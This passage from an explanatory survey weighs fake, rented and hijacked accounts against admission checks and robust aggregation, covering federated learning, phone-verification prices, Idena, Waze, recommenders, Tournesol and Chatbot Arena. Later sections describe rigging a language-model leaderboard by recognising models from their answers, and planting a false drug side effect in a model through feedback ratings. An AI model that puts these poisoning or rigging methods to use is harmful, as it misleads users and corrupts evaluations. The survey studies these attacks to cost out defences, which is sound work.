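They recommend using the gate followed by a robust rule, and the two work well together. The gate prevents the attacker from raising the number of participants above ten, and the median then tolerates up to four malicious ones. But the malicious hospitals in these tests used a crude attack. Carefully designed updates, like those of Fang and colleagues, can distort the median even when they come from a minority of accounts, and a gate does not prevent that. The ten hospitals were also slices of one hospital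 system's records, so they probably resembled each other more than real hospitals would, which makes the median more effective.

### Accounts for sale

A phone number is easier to buy than a hospital licence. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index in December 2025, which tracks what vendors charge to receive a text-message code for a new account on more than 500 platforms. These vendors run farms of thousands of SIM cards, and they can spread the cost of each card over many sales because it can be used on hundreds of platforms.

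In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Prices also varied by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

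A purchase doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90 per cent with another. If a buyer pays the average American price for each attempt and gets no refund for failures, a working account costs about $1.24 at the lower rate and 29 cents at the higher one. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Platforms now block many virtual numbers, but a number from a physical card looks like any other customer's.

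The prices suggest that regulation can make fake accounts more expensive. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. A Russian ban on registering accounts for third parties led vendors to suspend Russian numbers by September 2025, although vendors in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. If an operator accepts phone numbers from any country, attackers can buy them wherever they are cheapest, so a strict rule in Japan protects an operator only if it accepts only Japanese numbers.

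### People for hire

Personhood credentials are meant to remove this market, since nobody can manufacture a person. But people can rent out their credentials. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) documents how this happened on Idena, a blockchain network that launched in 2019 and gave each verified person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards.

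Every one to three weeks, all Idena participants solved six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. One person could complete the test for two accounts, or very rarely three, but not for a hundred. The network also discouraged account sales by locking a fifth of each account's earnings. The original owner could withdraw this share at any time, but doing so destroyed the account, so a buyer could lose the account right after paying for it.

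Both measures worked during the study. Bots failed the puzzles, and outright sales did not take hold. But organisers whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call puppeteers recruited real people to solve the puzzles, then used those people's secret keys to control their accounts. Each participant had between $2 and $14 at stake for about half an hour's work. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 per cent of accounts, and three of them controlled about 19 per cent. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, which if anything makes these unflattering findings more credible.

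Had Idena's accounts been clients in federated learning and the 23 entities worked together, they would have been uncomfortably close to the median's limit.

A rented account resembles both a compromised account and a Sybil. It belongs to a real person, as a compromised account does, but the attacker doesn't have to break into it or forge an identity. If its owner joined only for the money, it also increases the number of participants without reducing the number of honest ones, as a Sybil does.

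Each Idena account also earned rewards, and a puppeteer who controlled the account could keep part of them. An extra account may therefore have earned the puppeteer more than it cost. The same could happen in any training network that pays contributors per account.

Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish two goals of a personhood scheme: ensuring that each account belongs to a different human, and ensuring that those humans act independently. Idena largely achieved the first, but no puzzle or iris scan can test whether people act independently.

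### Stolen keys and careless issuers

A thief who copies a hospital's signing key can send updates in its name until somebody notices and the issuer revokes the credential. Each theft gives the thief one account, so this is an ordinary takeover.

An attacker gains far more by corrupting the issuer. Tertulino and colleagues note that an issuer who signs credentials for fictitious hospitals makes the Sybil attack fully possible again. Their blockchain can't prevent this, but it records who authorised each member, which helps an auditor afterwards.

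The risk grows when an operator accepts several issuers. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) analyses a scheme in which websites accept anonymous tokens from any issuer on a public list. If one issuer signs tokens without checking anybody, every site that accepts its tokens lets in machines until that issuer is removed from the list.

Even honest issuers add up. If issuer $i$ allows each person $k_i$ tokens per period, a person can appear on one site as up to

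$$g = \sum_i k_i$$

different visitors. An operator who accepts five honest issuers, each with a strict limit of one, still allows five accounts per person. By the conversion between entities and identities given earlier, the median then tolerates only one dishonest person in six instead of one in two. Accepting more issuers keeps fewer people out but gives each attacker more accounts.

### Personhood credentials in 2026

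The largest private scheme is World, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. By April 2026 it claimed 18 million verified users, about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that World also offers weaker checks, based on an official document or a selfie. An operator who accepts World's credentials needs to know which check the user passed, since a selfie gives the lowest assurance.

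Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists bans or enforcement action against the scheme in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea. It also quotes a security executive who criticises World for paying consumers in cryptocurrency to enrol, citing the example of a teenager in Nairobi who signs up for $40 in tokens. Someone who enrols for the money might well rent out their credential too.

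A World credential does not guarantee that a human is doing the work. In October, World announced a service that lets banks recognise AI agents acting for verified people, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents*. This need not be a serious problem for a learning system, as long as it counts all of one person's agents as one participant.

Every European Union member state has to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026, and each wallet holds identification data unique to one person within that state. In Porcelli's proposal, the wallet shows this data to a single registered issuer. The issuer signs a batch of tokens without seeing them (a blind signature), and the person's browser spends one token at each site. The token shows the site only that a trusted issuer vouched for somebody. Even if the site and the issuer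 compare records, the tokens don't reveal who visited, although the timing of requests may give hints.

At present this scheme would not limit anyone to a fixed number of accounts. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet generates, and users can delete a pseudonym and get a new one. Porcelli acknowledges that the limit will bind people only when wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym, and no current wallet does. He also expects issuers to set the limit $k$ well above what ordinary reading needs. A high limit does little harm on a news site, but a federated learning server that treated each token as a participant would give every person $k$ votes.

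Strong anonymity also stops a learning system's server from linking an account's visits, so the server can't keep the history that FoolsGold depends on, and it can't ban anyone. A pseudonym that stays the same at one site but differs between sites would work better, because the server could exclude a person without knowing who they are. Porcelli includes such pseudonyms in an ideal version of his scheme that nobody can deploy yet.

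Privacy from the state is weaker. A government that runs the issuer, or obtains its records, can see who holds tokens and how often they collect new ones, but not where they use them. It can also stop a person from getting new tokens by revoking their identification data. Network addresses can still identify visitors who don't use Tor.

Identity checks exclude people who can't enrol. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) warns that digital identity exposes people to exclusion, loss, theft and coercion, and argues for participation rights that don't depend on identity. In machine learning, exclusion also affects the model. If a keyboard app trains only on users with a European digital identity wallet, it learns less about how everyone else writes. A hospital consortium might lose data from a charity clinic that has unusual patients but lacks the right licence.

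### How many accounts a budget buys

An admission check can rarely make extra accounts impossible, but it can put a price on them. Suppose an attacker has a budget $B$ and each admitted account costs $c$, whether the attacker buys it, rents it or forges papers for it. The attacker gets $B/c$ accounts, rounded down. With $K$ honest participants, the attacker's share is about

$$\frac{B/c}{K + B/c} = \frac{B}{B + cK} .$$

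This share is what the aggregation rule has to tolerate. If the rule's guarantee holds below a share $q$, the price has to satisfy

$$c > \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{B}{K} .$$

For the median, $q$ is one half, so the price has to exceed the attacker's budget divided by the number of honest participants.

The next table applies this to an attacker with $1,000 and a system with 1,000 honest participants. It uses the Cambridge prices and the $25 estimate for a phone, and counts only the cost of admission.

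| Check | Price per account | Accounts | Attacker's share | Median's condition | Trimmed mean's condition (10% cut at each end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British phone number | $0.10 | 10,000 | 91% | Fails | Fails |
| American phone number | $0.26 | 3,846 | 79% | Fails | Fails |
| Australian phone number | $3.24 | 308 | 24% | Holds | Fails |
| Japanese phone number | $4.93 | 202 | 17% | Holds | Fails |
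| Physical phone | $25 | 40 | 4% | Holds | Holds |

An operator should keep the attacker's share of accounts well below the point where a condition fails. At the Japanese price, the attacker holds 17 per cent of accounts. With that share, the PoisonedFL attack of Xie and colleagues ruined models trained with the trimmed mean and MultiKrum. A target of 1 per cent would be safer but requires a price of about $99 per account.

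If everybody pays that price, the 1,000 honest participants spend $99,000 in total to keep out an attacker with $1,000, so a flat fee is a poor defence. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, an informal note, suggests judging a scheme by what an attacker pays for each account after the first. Ideally the first account is free and the rest are unaffordable. Personhood and institutional credentials come closer to this than phone numbers do, because an honest participant needs only one and already qualifies for it.

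Raising the price of fakes eventually stops helping, because the attacker can switch to takeovers. Reaching the share $q$ takes $1/(1-q)$ times as many fakes as takeovers, so if a takeover costs $d$, the cheapest attack costs about

$$qK \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{c}{1-q},\; d\right).$$

The botnet prices of Mozaffari and colleagues imply a cost of $100 per compromised client. In a system with 1,000 honest participants that aggregates with the median, an attacker needs to control half of the participants. Adding 1,000 fakes costs $10,000 at $10 each and $50,000 at $50 each. If fakes cost $500 each, the attack still costs $50,000, because the attacker can take over 500 honest participants' accounts instead. Once a fake costs more than $50, the operator would do better to spend money on securing its members' devices.

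The cost of an attack also depends on how long an account lasts. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) define this cost as a function $C(s,T)$, the least an attacker must spend to keep the influence of $s$ participants for $T$ periods. If accounts have a one-off price and the attacker can reuse them, the cost stops growing with time. If each account needs fresh effort from a separate person in every period, the cost grows in proportion to $sT$. They add that credentials provide this protection only if people can't resell or share them and automated agents can't generate them. These conditions partly failed on Idena.

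If each account costs a one-off $1, the attacker's $1,000 buys 1,000 accounts for a year of training. If each account costs $1 a month, the same money pays for only 83 accounts for a year, but it could instead pay for 1,000 accounts in the final month, when poisoning may be hardest to repair. A recurring price therefore needs a waiting period, so that an account's updates count only after its owner has paid for some time.

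The formula no longer holds if an issuer is corrupt, because the attacker pays one bribe and then gets accounts for almost nothing. Suppose breaking into a hospital costs $250,000 and bribing an official at the ministry costs $500,000. Defeating the median by break-ins takes five hospitals, or $1.25 million. An attacker who bribes the official instead spends $500,000 and needs only ten signatures, one for each fake hospital. The consortium could require a second issuer to approve each newcomer, or it could admit at most two new members a month. Admitting ten fake hospitals would then take five months, which would give the real hospitals time to investigate members they had never heard of.

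## Does the distinction hold for systems that learn from ratings and votes?

A traffic map learns from the speeds that phones report, a video site from its users' ratings, and a leaderboard from votes. The people who supply this data don't train models, so an attacker doesn't need patient records or much computing power, and a fake account can send exactly what a real one would. A captured account therefore loses much of the advantage over a fake one that real data gave it in federated learning.

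The arithmetic of adding and replacing accounts stays the same, but it applies to each item separately. If a site has a million honest users but only a thousand rate a given film, an attacker only has to outvote those thousand. The number of accounts an attacker controls is also a poor measure of their influence if one account can send 10,000 ratings.

### Simulated cars on a traffic map

Waze, a navigation app, estimates traffic from the movements of its users' phones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, ran the app in phone emulators and fed it false positions. On a road with no other Waze users, one simulated car moving slowly was enough to make the app show a traffic jam. The app sends real drivers another way if the detour looks faster. (The researchers tested on empty roads at night and stopped if a real user came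 near.)

On a busier road the attacker has to outvote the real cars. To find out how Waze combines conflicting reports, Wang and colleagues drove fast and slow groups of simulated cars past the same point. If the larger group has $n_1$ cars at speed $v_1$, the smaller group has $n_2$ cars, and the average speed of all the cars is $\bar v$, Waze's estimate was close to

$$\frac{n_1 v_1 + n_2 \bar v}{n_1+n_2}.$$

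This formula gives extra weight to the majority. On highways, Waze showed a jam when its estimate fell below about 40 miles per hour. Suppose real cars drive at 65 and fakes report 10. With a plain average, fakes would have to make up just over 45 per cent of the cars to create a jam. With the formula, they would need a majority, as they would against the median. If there are ten real cars, the attacker would have to add eleven fakes or hijack six of the real phones.

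Adding eleven fakes was far easier. A laptop could run only ten emulators, but Wang and colleagues worked out how the app communicates with Waze's server and replaced the emulators with short scripts. One server then ran 1,000 simulated cars using 2 per cent of its processor. Another script could register 1,000 accounts a day. The latest version of the app required a text-message code, but Waze still accepted registrations through older versions that didn't.

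An attacker could also use the fake accounts to track people. Waze showed users the positions of others nearby, and the attacker could request positions in any area without claiming to be there. With 20 simulated devices, the researchers followed their own test vehicle across Los Angeles and captured 16 of the 18 positions it reported. In April 2016 Waze began collecting positions only while users were driving, and it hid where trips started and ended.

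Wang and colleagues proposed detecting fake accounts through physical encounters between phones. The server has one phone broadcast a random network name over Wi-Fi and a nearby phone report the name it receives. In highway tests, this worked 98 per cent of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10 per cent of the time beyond 140 metres. Each successful exchange links the two phones' accounts. Scripts can't have physical encounters with real phones, so fake accounts can connect to the rest of the network only through phones the attacker carries around. The SybilRank algorithm then follows random links outwards from a few trusted places, such as hotels with known Wi-Fi networks, and flags the accounts it rarely reaches as suspicious.

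The simulation had 10,000 real users and 1,000 fakes. When all the fakes were connected through one account on a real phone, SybilRank gave a randomly chosen fake a lower score than a randomly chosen real user more than 98 per cent of the time. To reduce this to chance, the attacker needed at least 500 phones. At the earlier estimate of $25 each, 500 phones would cost $12,500, and somebody would have to drive them around. The simulated encounters between users came from a mathematical model of how people meet, so the numbers might differ in a real city.

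By contrast, a hijacked phone that belongs to a commuter has genuine encounters with many other phones, so the graph gives no reason to suspect it. The attacker could also use it to connect fakes to the network. A single accepted account can still make an empty road appear jammed.

### Earning influence by being right

Someone who follows a recommendation usually finds out whether it was any good. Resnick and Sami use this feedback in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* to decide how much influence each rater should have. Their algorithm, the Influence Limiter, keeps a separate record for each person who receives recommendations. When that person later rates an item, the system checks whether each earlier rating of the item made the prediction more or less accurate.

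Every account starts with an allowance of $c/n$, which grows when its ratings help and shrinks when they do harm. The system scales down the effect of each new rating so that the rating can't do more harm than the remaining allowance. Over its lifetime, an account can therefore do at most $c/n$ more harm than good, and an attacker with $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ more harm than good in total.

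The operator chooses $n$ and $c$ in advance, so the theorem covers only up to $n$ fakes. Doubling the number of fakes doubles the bound. The bound also counts only each rating's effect on the next prediction. An attacker might submit ratings that distort later predictions, a case Resnick and Sami leave for future work.

The protection also limits honest newcomers, whose ratings the system mostly ignores at first. Suppose each helpful rating doubles a rater's allowance, and a rater has full influence once the allowance reaches 1. With $c = 1$, a newcomer needs ten helpful ratings to gain full influence if the system protects against 1,000 fakes, and 20 if it protects against a million. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to $\log(n/c)$, and that no equally robust algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

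With enough fakes, some will look like experts by luck. If 1,000 fakes guess at random whether somebody will like each of ten films, on average about one of them gets all ten right. With a million fakes, about one gets 20 right in a row. The more fakes there might be, the longer the record a system needs before it can rely on anyone's ratings. If the number of fakes is unlimited, no record is long enough, so no useful recommender can resist them in this sense.

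An attacker who takes over an established account doesn't have this problem. If its owner's ratings have removed five units of error, the attacker can add about five units back before the allowance runs out. The theorem still holds, because the account has done no more than $c/n$ of net harm since it joined. But the person receiving the recommendations loses all the benefit of the owner's earlier ratings.

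*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, allows an unlimited number of fake accounts over time by limiting how many can vote on any one item. The system recommends items that are either good or bad to a particular user, such as news stories. New accounts start with no trust. The system recommends an item if its voters have enough combined trust, and if no item qualifies, it picks one at random. When a random pick is good, the system shares a fixed amount of starting trust among the item's untrusted voters and then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it. When any recommendation is bad, the system halves the trust of those who voted for it.

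A thousand fakes voting for one item thus get no more starting trust between them than ten would. Nobody gains trust from an item that already had enough trusted votes, so fakes can't build a reputation by voting for obvious winners. Yu and colleagues prove that the expected number of bad recommendations grows at most in proportion to

$$D \log M,$$

where $M$ is the largest number of fake votes on any item. $D$ is the smallest number of honest raters with similar taste who have between them voted for a large share of the good items, such as 60 per cent.

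In a test of this defence on a year of data from the news site Digg, about 12 per cent of recommendations were bad when each story had ten billion fake votes against an average of 1,239 honest ones. This fell to 4 per cent for someone who had used the system for a month before the attack began. The site could limit fake votes to ten billion by making each voting account solve a one-minute computational puzzle every week, since an attacker would then need about a million machines to reach that number.

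Yu and colleagues count stolen and bribed accounts as Sybils, because their theorem usually treats losing an honest rater as the same as adding one fake vote. By their formula, if there are 1,000 honest votes, raising the number of fake votes per story from 1,000 to ten billion less than triples the bound on bad recommendations. The exception is a rater whom the user can't easily replace. Suppose five honest raters cover most of the good stories, and after one of them is lost, it takes six raters to cover as many. That raises the bound by 20 per cent, the same increase as multiplying the ten billion fake votes by more than a hundred. In federated learning, capturing the only hospital that treats a certain kind of patient does similar damage.

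### Vouching and voting rights

Personal recommendations can use each user's own experience to judge the raters. A public score is the same for everybody, so the operator needs some other reason to trust one voter more than another. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, bases this trust on an email address or a recommendation from a trusted member. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the scoring system that the site has used since September 2023. Tournesol has more than 10,000 active users, who have made over 190,000 comparisons.

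A member starts with a trust of 1 if their email address comes from an organisation that controls who gets one, such as the World Health Organization. A member with a free email address starts at 0. Members can vouch for each other, but the system divides a member's trust equally among everyone they vouch for, plus five imaginary people, and passes on only 80 per cent of each share. A fully trusted member who vouches for one newcomer gives that person a trust of about 0.13. If the member vouches for 1,000 fake accounts instead, those accounts receive a combined trust of about 0.8.

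The fakes can then vouch for more fakes, but each step passes on at most 80 per cent of what the previous one received. The total trust that one fully trusted member can create is therefore at most

$$0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots = 4,$$

however many fakes there are. In the vouching systems that Douceur analysed, an attacker who had enough accounts to vouch for one fake could admit any number.

Tournesol's users wanted untrusted newcomers to have some influence. The system therefore gives insufficiently trusted voters extra weight, up to a total of 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight on a video. If trusted voters have a combined weight of 30, everyone else shares up to 5. Ten newcomers with no trust get 0.5 each. If 990 fakes join them, each account gets only 0.005, and the ten real newcomers have 0.05 between them. The fakes can take nearly all the influence reserved for newcomers, though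 they can't outvote the trusted members.

When the system combines the votes, each unit of weight can move a video's internal score by at most 0.1. If the score starts at zero, this is about 10 points on a displayed scale from −100 to 100. Fake accounts with no trust can therefore move an otherwise unrated video by at most about 20 points.

As with the median, taking over a fully trusted account can have twice the effect of adding one. The captured account can also vouch for fakes, which gives them up to four more units of weight. This resembles the hybrid attack in federated learning, with trust in place of data. Hoang and colleagues tested the system on simulated communities but assumed that everyone with a trusted address was honest, so they didn't measure this attack. They did find that a looser limit on each voter's influence gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy.

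### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site names the models only after the vote, so an attacker who wants to rig the ranking first has to recognise the models from their answers.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that it is easy to identify which model wrote an answer. The researchers collected answers from 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words each one used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier recognised most models more than 95 per cent of the time. They then used 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model appears.

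| Target and goal | Votes needed | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2nd place to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B, from 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker submits far more prompts than votes because most pairs don't include the target. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use the other pairs too. The site computes all the scores together, so the result of one contest affects models that took no part in it. If the target is just behind a rival, the attacker can cast false votes against the rival itself, or against models the rival has often beaten so that those wins count for less.

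In the simulation, rigging 20,000 contests raised the target by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target. Those 20,000 votes were just over 1 per cent of the total, far below the majority an attacker needs to break a median. These figures assume that the attacker recognises every model. When half the contests were unrecognisable, the better strategy still gained six places. The target rose five or six places even when it never appeared. A further 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the gain by about one place at most.

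Min and colleagues tested three defences. One suspends an account that gives the same response 100 times in a row, such as declining to vote on every pair without the target. It removed 80 per cent of the gain from that strategy, but an attacker can avoid it by voting at random on the other pairs. Another compares an account's votes with those of ordinary users, but an attacker who knows the public ranking can vote normally part of the time. When about 20 per cent of votes were normal, the test caught only 20 per cent of the rigging, and the attacker lost less than 15 per cent of the gain. In *Exploring and Mitigating*, the operator publishes a slightly wrong ranking to expose attackers who copy it, but adding more errors makes the ranking less useful to everyone else.

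Both of these defences work by testing accounts, and both become weaker if an attacker has many. If the site allowed 100 prompts per account, moving Claude from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts. Each would cast one or two votes on average, too few for any statistical test to reveal much.

The third defence checks each vote separately, so the number of accounts makes no difference. It discards a vote if past results suggest the winner was unlikely to win. At the strictest setting tested, which discards any result with less than a 30 per cent chance, the two better strategies still gained six or seven places. The filter also discards honest votes for the weaker model, which would make it harder for an underrated model to rise.

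Researchers on both papers warned Chatbot Arena in August and September 2024. By January 2025 the site already limited how fast users could vote, blocked bots and looked for malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. It said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Requiring a login may change who votes and what they ask, so it could affect the ranking even without an attack.

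### Poisoning a model through its feedback buttons

Developers also train language models on the ratings that users give to answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how an ordinary user could use these ratings to change what a model tells everyone else. The user can only approve or reject the model's answers, not write them, but could introduce new information through the prompt.

For example, the attacker could invent a side effect of a drug and ask the model to choose at random between a sentence that mentions it and one that doesn't. Whenever the model outputs the false sentence, the attacker approves it. Training on these ratings makes the model more likely to produce the false sentence. In the experiments, such changes also appeared in conversations that didn't include the attacker's prompt.

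Hundreds of examples were enough to produce a measurable effect, even when the training data also contained honest feedback. This may be partly because honest users seldom rate answers about the same invented fact, so their ratings do little to correct it. The attacker needs no more access than an ordinary user has. If the developer trains on everything an account submits, one account could supply all the examples, and it would make little difference whether the account was fake, stolen or the attacker's own.

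### Limits on accounts and limits on contributions

*Exploring and Mitigating* gives a formula for the cost of rigging a leaderboard that also works for other kinds of feedback. If the attack takes $N$ contributions and the operator accepts at most $m$ from each account, it costs

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}},$$

where $c_{\text{account}}$ is the price of an account, $c_{\text{action}}$ the cost of one contribution and $c_{\text{setup}}$ any fixed cost, such as training a classifier. Without defences, one account is enough to rig the leaderboard, and the total is about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier.

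The table shows how many accounts an attacker needs under different limits. It assumes 300 examples for the feedback attack.

| Attack | Contributions | Accounts, no limit | Accounts, 100 contributions each | Accounts, one contribution each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake jam on an empty road | 1 slow car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False fact through feedback | 300 ratings | 1 | 3 | 300 |
| Claude from 5th place to 1st | 206,000 prompts | 1 | 2,060 | 206,000 |

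At the American price of $0.26 for a verified phone number, 2,060 accounts cost about $536 and three accounts cost 78 cents. If each account needs its own $25 phone, they cost $51,500 and $75. An identity check can therefore protect the leaderboard fairly well if the site also limits each account, but it barely affects the feedback attack unless the developer accepts very few ratings per person.

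A limit's effect also depends on the period over which it applies. If an account can make 100 contributions a day, an attacker with one account needs more than five years to submit 206,000 prompts but only three days to submit 300 ratings.

An operator can instead make each contribution more expensive, which works equally well whether the attacker has one account or a thousand. For the leaderboard, the researchers suggest ignoring prompts that someone has already used. They estimate that a new prompt with its own classifier costs the attacker about $2.20. That comes to $453,200 if all 206,000 prompts have to be new, but only about $6,900 if the attacker can reuse a prompt until it leads to a vote. Min and colleagues' classifier weakens this defence further. It identified the right model out of 25 about 79 per cent of the time on prompts it had never seen, so an attacker with such a classifier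 doesn't need to train a new one for every prompt.

A developer could refuse to train on a new claim from user feedback until many separate accounts have approved it. If the threshold were 1,000 accounts, one person with one account could no longer teach the model a false claim, and the price of extra accounts would matter again. The attack would cost $260 with American phone numbers, or $25,000 with a phone for each account. But the developer would lose correct feedback on subjects that fewer than 1,000 people ask about.
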